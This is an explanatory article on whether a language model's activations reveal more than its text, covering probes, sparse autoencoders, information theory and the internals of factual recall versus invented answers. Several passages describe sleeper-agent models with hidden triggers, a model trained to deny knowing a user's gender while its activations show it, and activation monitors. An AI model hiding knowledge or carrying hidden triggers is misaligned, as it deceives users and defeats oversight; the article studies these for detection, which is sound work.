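# Do a Language Model's Activations Reveal More Than Its Text?

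## What are activations, and how does a model's text come out of them?

A large language model is a neural network that extends text one short piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. This training sets its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed afterwards. When someone types a prompt, the model uses the prompt and its weights to compute lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to a reply. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, and an ordinary user sees only the output text.

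Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations as it runs, and the field of mechanistic interpretability studies them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. One practical question within that gap is whether someone who reads the activations learns anything that a careful reader of the text would miss.

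### From prompt to next word

Given the prompt "Marie Curie was born in", the model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word makes one token, there are five. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called the token's embedding. It also adds information about word order at this step or, in many recent designs, a little later.

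Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer consists of a stack of layers that work on these lists in turn. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's list to another's, and the second part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their result to the list and leave the rest of it standing. After n layers the list for a given token is therefore a running sum:

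hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are what each layer's attention part and MLP have added. The formula leaves out some rescaling between the steps. This sum is usually called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers use what earlier layers added to it. Researchers usually use "the activation" at a certain layer and token to mean the value of this sum at that point, though the separate outputs of attention and the MLP are also activations.

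In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, each list holds 2,560 numbers and there are 34 layers, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With one list per token after every layer, the five-token prompt produces about 435,000 numbers. Large models have lists several times as long.

In attention, the model computes three shorter lists from each token's list, called the query, key and value. It measures how well the current token's query matches the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Each layer runs many of these units, called attention heads, in parallel. At the word "in", one head might put most of its weight on "Curie" and so bring information about the name to the position where the model predicts the next word. Each token can draw only on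 itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers who want to know what a model is about to print often look there first. The MLPs seem to handle much of the retrieval of stored facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held just three tokens, "Warsaw" with a score of 4, "Poland" with 2 and "Paris" with 0, the three powers would be 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner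 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) ends its account of the process with this step, called sampling. Some users turn off the randomness and always take the top token, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds the new token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again to produce the next one.

The text shows which word was drawn, but not how likely each word was. A reader who sees "Warsaw" does not learn that "Poland" was also fairly likely. About one time in sixty, the draw would give "Paris", and nothing in the sentence would show how unlikely that word had been.

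### What the model keeps and what the reader sees

Generating the next token requires a query only for the newest token, but the keys and values of all the earlier ones. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that software commonly stores those keys and values in a key-value cache and reuses them, which avoids processing the whole prompt again for every new token. In practice, the model fills the cache for the entire prompt in one pass, then adds an entry at every layer for each further token. These entries take up far more space than the text. For a token of a few letters, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, stores 0.33 megabytes, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

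So a model carries many numbers forward from word to word, besides the words. It caches them to save time, and the size of the cache alone doesn't show that it holds a second, hidden message. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic. Qasim and colleagues deleted the cache in six small models, recomputed everything, and got exactly the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding each time. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, but the result follows from the architecture, so there is little reason to expect larger models of the same design to differ. Whether activations in general can hold information that the text lacks is a separate question.

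The reader sees the transcript, which consists of the prompt, any reasoning the model displays, and the answer. "What the model says" means the answer, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and any confidence it states, such as "I am fairly sure" or "about 90% certain". Stated confidence is different from the probabilities in the previous section. A model produces "90% certain" by drawing tokens, just as it produces "Warsaw", and the figure may not match the 86.7% that the softmax gave to "Warsaw" in the example.

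### Three sentences of the same form

Suppose a model gets three requests. The first is for Marie Curie's birthplace, and the model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." The second is for the birthplace of Teodor Brankwell, a chemist who never existed. A model may well reply that it has no record of him, but this one writes "Teodor Brankwell was born in Leeds." The third is for the opening line of a story about a chemist, and the model writes "Ilse Marrant was born in Trieste."

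On the obvious reading, the first sentence comes from parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights during training. The second is a made-up answer, presented as fact although the model has no stored information about the man. The third is made up at the user's request. All three have the same grammar and the same even tone, so someone who saw only the sentences would have little basis for telling which was which.

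Different processes inside a model could produce the same words, and the full transcript only partly helps to tell them apart. It shows that the third prompt explicitly asks for a story, and anyone can look up where Curie was born. But looking up the answer only shows whether it is true, not how the model produced it. "Warsaw" might come from a stored fact about Curie's birth, or it might be a lucky guess from a loose association between Curie, Poland and the best-known Polish city. A story about Curie could open with the same sentence that answers the factual question. And when a user asks about Brankwell in good faith, nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

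The words "knows" and "believes" refer here only to things that someone can measure. "The model knows where Curie was born" might mean that it answers correctly however the user phrases the question, or that a researcher can recover the right city from its activations even when it prints another. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, and neither result implies awareness or conviction of the human kind.

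### Tools for reading activations and for changing them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To build one that detects made-up answers, the researcher would collect many answers, label each as recalled or made up, record the activation at one chosen layer and token, and fit a weight to every number in the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w holds the fitted weights and b is a constant. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three made-up answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three recalled answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the made-up answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. The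 AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it is useful for comparing probes, but it does not show how many false alarms a given cut-off would raise. If made-up answers are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the AUROC is high.

Probes can work well with only a few examples. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues probed "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain year, appears in the prompt. They averaged the activations for a few exchanges in which the model answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages as their direction. Scoring new prompts along that direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the exchanges contained neither the trigger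 nor the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts were so far apart in these models that many directions would have separated them. A high score can also come from the probe itself, since a flexible enough classifier will find patterns in noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

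A probe can find only what its maker thought to look for, a limit noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept a direction that spans many of those numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network designed to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from the remaining entries. Training penalises it for rebuilding inaccurately and for using too many entries. Each entry in the longer list corresponds to a direction in the activation, and researchers call it a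 feature if it responds to a recognisable concept. They usually identify the concept by collecting the inputs that make the entry largest, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, so the label is an interpretation added afterwards by a person or an automated system. The rebuilding is imperfect, and some features turn out to have no effect on what the model does.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation during a run to see whether the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher might run the model on "Albert Einstein was born in", copy the activation at "Einstein", and use it to replace the one at "Curie" in the first prompt. If "Ulm" becomes the most likely next word, the copied activation contains information that the model uses to choose the city. In ablation, the researcher instead removes something, such as the part of an activation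 that lies along a probe's direction, and checks whether the output gets worse. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the removed information, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

Interventions matter because a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. The information may be left over from an earlier step and not used by any later layer. Or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. For example, if a probe for made-up answers was trained on a set where most of the invented people had unusual names, it could be detecting unusual names instead.

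Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to measure the difference. They used a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, another Google model, which they instructed to judge factual statements falsely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the features high on both lists flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%. This is a preprint about one model and one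 task, and the smaller gap on held-out statements suggests that the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the probe-only features still flipped many more answers than removing random ones, so the probe was picking up some of what drove the answers and a good deal that did not.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes can't read much from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching their activations no longer changed the answer.

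A probe used to flag made-up answers only needs to be accurate on new cases, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. But a probe alone can't show that the model printed "Warsaw" because it retrieved a stored fact about Curie, since that is a claim about causes.

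## Can activations hold information that the text does not?

A model computes its activations from its tokens and weights, so anyone who has both can run the tokens through the model again and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, in this case classifiers trained to read the activations behind a model's answer. The monitors did almost as well with activations recomputed by replaying the exact prompt and answer as with activations saved during the original run.

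It seems to follow that activations can't contain anything new. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an exact form of this argument. It measures the uncertainty about a property Y by its entropy H(Y), in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in that uncertainty when someone learns X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

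According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase this amount. For any function f,

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let T be the transcript, W the weights and A the activations, and let Y be any property of interest, such as whether the answer is made up. Since A is a function of T and W, it has at most as much information about Y as they have together. For someone who already has T and W, learning A changes nothing:

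I(A; Y | T, W) = H(Y | T, W) − H(Y | T, W, A) = 0

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to BERT, an early transformer from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Many researchers were then training probes to find grammar in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues proved that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences share the same activations. They concluded that if probes measure mutual information, searching for grammar in activations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

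The argument applies only when the transcript includes every token the model processed and nobody interfered with the run. A user who can't see a developer's hidden instructions doesn't have the full transcript. Oldfield and colleagues also interfered with a model on purpose, to check that their monitors worked. They added a fixed random vector, with its sign flipped at random, to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, at the answer token. The text didn't reveal the sign, but the monitors learned to identify it from the activations. In ordinary use nobody injects vectors, so any advantage of reading activations must come from something that the person reading the text lacks.

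### An observer without the weights

Most users of commercial models never get the weights, so the relevant quantity for them is I(A; Y | T), without W. It can be well above zero. Suppose two models both print the correct birthplace of an obscure chemist, but one learned it in training and the other guessed. A reader who sees the answer and thinks each model equally likely to have written it needs one more bit of information to know whether it was recalled or guessed. If the activations differ recognisably between the two cases, they provide that bit. A reader who also had the weights could recompute the activations, so seeing them would add nothing.

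*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that researchers had trained to keep the user's gender secret. When asked for the gender, the model wrote that it had no information about it and could not determine it from the conversation. Tools that read the model's activations during that refusal picked up strong signals for "female", while a reader of the exchange would see only the denial.

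### What one printed word leaves out

A second loss occurs when the software draws a token. Suppose someone asks two models where a little-known baseball player was born, and both print "Portland". The first model gave "Portland" a probability of 0.95 and "Salem" 0.05. The second gave "Portland" 0.40, "Salem" 0.30 and "Seattle" 0.30. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log₂ p, which gives

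first model: −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

second model: −(0.40 log₂ 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 log₂ 0.30) ≈ 1.57 bits

The two printed answers are identical, but the second model was over five times as uncertain by this measure. Its activations at the last token determine all three probabilities, so anyone who reads them can tell the models apart.

But someone who reads only the text can also tell the two models apart by asking the same question repeatedly. The probability that five independent draws all give "Portland" is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for the first model and 0.40⁵, or about 1%, for the second. A few dozen draws would give a fair estimate of each model's probability of printing "Portland", and some detectors of made-up answers use this kind of sampling. Repeated sampling fails under greedy decoding because both models then print "Portland" every time.

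Oldfield and colleagues measured how useful the lost probabilities can be. They had models read anecdotes from online forums and judge whether the writer was in the wrong, choosing between two permitted answers. Each prompt hinted at the verdict the user preferred, and the researchers wanted to predict whether a model that followed the hint would have answered differently without it. They scored each case by the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, reasoning that a model with only a slight preference for the hinted answer had probably been swayed by the hint. This score reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 in four models, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for asking the models themselves. It was much less reliable for anecdotes where a light rewording changed whether the hint mattered, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the rest.

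Some of what happens inside a model has little or no effect on its output probabilities. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of personal research notes from Oliver's Notes, describes attention heads that lower a word's score because the word has already appeared in the text. For example, middle layers may strongly favour "Paris" and a later head may then lower its score, so that even a thousand samples would show little sign of the earlier preference.

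### Information that is there but out of reach

Mutual information places no limit on an observer's computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted enemy messages encrypted with a strong cipher. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages have as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computation could break the cipher, even though they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

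Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. V might be all linear probes, or all networks of a certain size. A rule f takes an observation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y. The remaining uncertainty is the average of −log f[x](y) under the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

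Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that X brings about for this observer, where H_V(Y) is the figure for the best rule that ignores X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a calculation can increase the usable information.

For example, suppose two witnesses each answer yes (1) or no (0), with all four combinations equally likely, and Y is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Together, the answers x₁ and x₂ determine Y, so they have one bit of mutual information with it. But a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the answers, and no choice of weights brings its average uncertainty about Y below one bit, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose a layer of the model adds the product p = x₁x₂. Y equals x₁ + x₂ − 2p, which a linear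 probe can compute, so the usable information rises to one bit, even though p was calculated entirely from x₁ and x₂.

A language model's layers do a lot to make information easier to use, which is probably the best general reason to expect reading activations to be informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result for an observer with few training examples. BERT's activations provably have the same information as the sentence, but they are much more useful to a system that has to learn from them. Layers can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a model may encode a property in such a nonlinear form that little of the information is usable, even though the total is high.

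The text also contains usable information, and how much depends on the method used to extract it. A linear probe given only which words occur in a prompt is a very weak method. Another large language model can process the same words through dozens of its own layers, and may recover whatever the first model's layers had made easy to extract.

### The prompt in disguise

Pimentel and colleagues had assumed that different sentences give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for transformers that generate text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. It isn't obvious that transformers are injective, because several of their parts can turn different lists of numbers into the same list. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains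 that, for this reason, transformers are not strictly invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs. But prompts are a much more restricted set, since a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many of them.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations at the last token as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by constructing a setting that separates the prompts, for instance one in which an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Developers draw a model's starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the chance that the weights start in a set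 with no volume is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, almost surely never moves the weights into that set.

They also looked for collisions in trained models. From 100,000 prompts they made about 5 billion pairs and found none whose last-token activations were closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, added each word in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared the results. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models.

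Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations. It works from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until the activation it computes matches the recorded one. It recovered every token in a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position in one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left designing an efficient method to future work.

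The theorem treats activations as numbers of unlimited precision, but real ones are rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Rounding also limits the number of possible activations. At 16 bits each, the 2,560 numbers in a Gemma 3-4B activation can take at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ combined values. The vocabulary has about 2¹⁸ tokens, so possible prompts longer than about 2,300 tokens outnumber possible activations, and some of them must share a final activation. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so this hardly matters for ordinary text of moderate length.

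Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states, or activations, "the prompt in disguise", mainly as a warning about privacy. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about a model from its activations, because a probe may only recover what is already in the prompt. Suppose a model gets most questions about minor medieval saints wrong. A probe meant to detect made-up answers could score well by recovering the topic from the activation and flagging every question about saints, which someone reading the questions could also do. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this is a practical concern. They trained one copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct prompts from activations and gave only the reconstructions to another copy. The second copy named a country's currency correctly 82% of the time, against 79%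 for a verbalizer (a model trained to describe activations in words) that had the activations. The verbalizer did better at naming an athlete's sport, with 84% against 76%.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that injectivity also means that when a probe fails to find some property of the prompt, the information is usually still in the activations. But each layer can extract only what its fixed weights allow, so the presence of information in Shannon's sense is almost no evidence that later layers use it.

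### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can use a lossless activation to work out anything that follows from the prompt, even if the model has not done so. The random-label check mentioned earlier, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is meant to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task that randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 fixed labels, so "cat" might always have label 17. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label.

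A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's success with grammar is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well on labels that had nothing to do with grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 12.2 points, to 80.6%, on the random ones.

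Pimentel and colleagues rejected this approach. They argued that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an activation that encodes the answer. They accepted that researchers would then learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT, and they recommended studying how easily a probe can extract information instead. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate and used Xu and colleagues' measure instead. On that view, researchers who choose a linear probe are making a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores something.

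Both positions seem right for different purposes. The most accurate probe is best for detecting made-up answers, but a claim that the model itself distinguishes them from recalled ones needs evidence that the probe didn't learn the distinction on its own. Control tasks are imperfect evidence of that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had suggested that the method did little learning of its own. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe.

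A control is most informative when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of thought into a run without one will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A similar control for a probe that detects made-up answers would shuffle the labels among questions on the same topic. If the probe had only learned to recognize a topic, such as medieval saints, it would do no better than its control.

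### Whom does an activation reader have to beat?

Even a selective probe may tell an observer nothing that the text wouldn't, so any claim about what activations add has to name the observer. Take the earlier example of the invented chemist, where a user asks in good faith and the model replies "Teodor Brankwell was born in Leeds." Four observers are worth distinguishing:

- One sees only the answer. This observer has almost nothing to go on, and a probe that does better has cleared a very low bar.
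- One sees the transcript. The prompt shows that the user wanted a fact and not a story, and the model may have expressed doubt in its chain of thought.
- One gives the transcript to another capable model. That model has parametric knowledge of its own and may find no trace of a chemist called Brankwell.
- One can rerun the model on altered prompts. This observer can ask twenty times, reword the question, ask who Brankwell's parents were, or substitute a name invented on the spot and see whether the model supplies a birthplace for that too.

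If privileged information means whatever a reader of the transcript can't recover, someone who can rerun the model may still be able to get it. Li and colleagues define the term more strictly, as information that is accessible from internal states but not through outside access such as prompting.

For some properties, a monitor is unlikely to do better than rerunning the model. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer by running the model with and without it. An observer who can do the same can get the correct label with one more run, while a monitor can at best predict it. But reruns reveal only behaviour. A model that recalls "Warsaw" and one that always guesses it could give the same replies to every question someone thinks to ask. Reruns also take extra time and computing power for each answer, while a linear probe needs little enough of both to run on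 every answer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculated how much one observer can gain over another. They compared an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt X with one that also sees the chain of thought Z. If δ is the gain in accuracy at predicting a property Y, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with information in natural-log units, where one bit is about 0.69. The same inequality holds if X is the whole transcript and Z the activations. If the activations add 0.005 units, for example, an ideal reader gains at most 10 percentage points. Real monitors fall short of the ideal, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two sources: a monitor may misjudge what the model will do given its reasoning, or it may fail to recognise the property even when it sees the output. The first error disappears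 if the monitor is the same model as the one it watches. A fair test of activations should therefore include a second copy of the model among the text readers. Against a weak reader, activations will get credit for things that were in the text all along.

Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing to measure what activations add to a baseline B. They train one probe on B and another on B together with the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. Comparing a probe on B with a probe on the activations alone can mislead, because each may capture part of the property that the other misses. In ELMo, this simpler comparison, with single-word embeddings as B, suggested that the first layer had 0.04 bits more information about parts of speech than the second. Conditional probing reduced the gap to 0.02 bits, because part of the first layer's lead came from information already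 in the embeddings. To detect made-up answers, one could use a strong reader's judgement of the transcript as B, and the activations would get credit only for correcting that reader's errors.

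## How does recalling a fact differ inside the model from making one up?

Researchers know most about how models recall facts from prompts like "Marie Curie was born in", where the prompt gives a subject (Marie Curie) and a relation (place of birth) and the model supplies the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran about 1,200 such prompts through each of two models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their experiments describe successful recall, and claims about made-up answers need other evidence.

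### From the subject to the answer

Recall begins at the last token of the subject ("Curie" in the Curie prompt), the first position where the model has the whole name. The relation comes later in the prompt, so the model can't use it yet, and the early and middle layers add many kinds of information about the person to the activation. To see what this information was, Geva and colleagues converted the activation into word scores, using the step the model normally applies to its final activation. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens in one of GPT-J's later layers included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, not counting common words. Before any layer had run, the share in GPT-2 was only about 19%, even for the most informative token of the subject's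 name.

Most of the added information comes from the MLPs. When the researchers switched off the early MLPs' output at this token for ten consecutive layers, the share of related tokens in GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Switching off the attention output instead lowered it by less than 30%.

In the second step, attention brings information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, the word "in". In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation at that position to extract one attribute, such as "Warsaw", from everything stored in the activation at "Curie".

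Geva and colleagues worked out this order by blocking attention between chosen pairs of tokens. They set a pair's attention score to minus infinity, so the softmax gave it zero weight and no information could pass directly between the two tokens. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers.

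The attention heads select the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top word, whereas the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation. The MLPs also promoted the answer in this way for 31.3% of prompts, including some of the same ones. So the three steps describe the most common way these models recall facts, but some facts are recalled another way. Reciting a memorised passage word for word may also work differently.

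### Familiar and unfamiliar names

If a model has stored nothing about a person, its early layers should add little information at the person's name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

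They then ran a sparse autoencoder on the activation at the last token of each name. Each feature's score was the fraction of known names on which it was active minus the fraction of unknown names, or the reverse for features that detect unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they chose the ones with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. The best ones in the 2-billion-parameter model were in the middle layers.

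One of these features was active on "Michael Jordan". Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and also on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", altered titles of a famous film and a famous song. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of the model answered questions about 100 unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer nearly every time. When the researchers instead altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer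 a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer once the feature was added.

The evidence that unfamiliarity causes refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that familiarity causes invention. The added vectors were also about twice the size of the activations, which is well outside normal operation, and their effect depended on their strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered model answered Berlin. With the "unknown" feature added at a strength of 200, it declined to answer, and at 500 it began describing him as a professional soccer player. The researchers used random features as a baseline and found similar but weaker effects in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

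These features also affect the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. In the heads that extract attributes, attention from the last position is stronger to a known name than to an unknown one. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" feature at a known name reduced this attention, while adding the "known" feature increased it. So when the "unknown" feature is active, the model may extract less about a name, even if it has something stored.

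The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before Google trained it to behave as an assistant. Base models mostly continue text and have no special training in when to decline a question. The same features control refusals in the chat model, so the later training probably connected refusal to an existing signal.

### A default refusal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced a particular token. In these graphs, features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar entities suppress them, and the model then answers.

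For example, Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it says that it doesn't know. But when the researchers switched on the features for a known answer during the Batkin question, Claude said that he plays chess. The model had no sport stored for him, so with the refusal suppressed, it produced a plausible one.

This can also happen without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Anthropic's explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't retrieve one of his papers. The feature responds to familiar names, and familiarity is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact the user wants.

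The evidence for this circuit has gaps. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of online research summaries. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attends to one token more than another. Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity has an important effect on attention in Gemma.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar experiment with the name Batkin. Amplifying features specific to Michael Jordan raised the probability of "basketball" as the next word from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely. This is weaker evidence that familiarity alone produces made-up answers, because features specific to Jordan probably also carry information about basketball. The intervention may therefore have supplied the answer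 as well as the familiarity.

The refusal features can also be active when the model has the answer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes a model told to act as a preschool student. When asked about the square root of 27, the model replied that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. The role had increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature. Without those instructions, the same model correctly simplified the root to 3√3. So someone who finds this feature active can predict that the model will decline to answer, but can't conclude that it lacks the knowledge.

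### What an invented name brings up

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared the facts that come up inside a model for real and invented names. The model was Phi-2, an open model from Microsoft with 2.7 billion parameters. Turning a middle-layer activation straight into word scores often gives common words such as "not" and "more", because the activations for different prompts have a lot in common. Tuomi therefore subtracts one activation from another first:

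score difference = (h_real − h_invented) · U

U is the table of weights that turns an activation into word scores. Words with large positive results are associated with the real name, and those with large negative results with the invented one.

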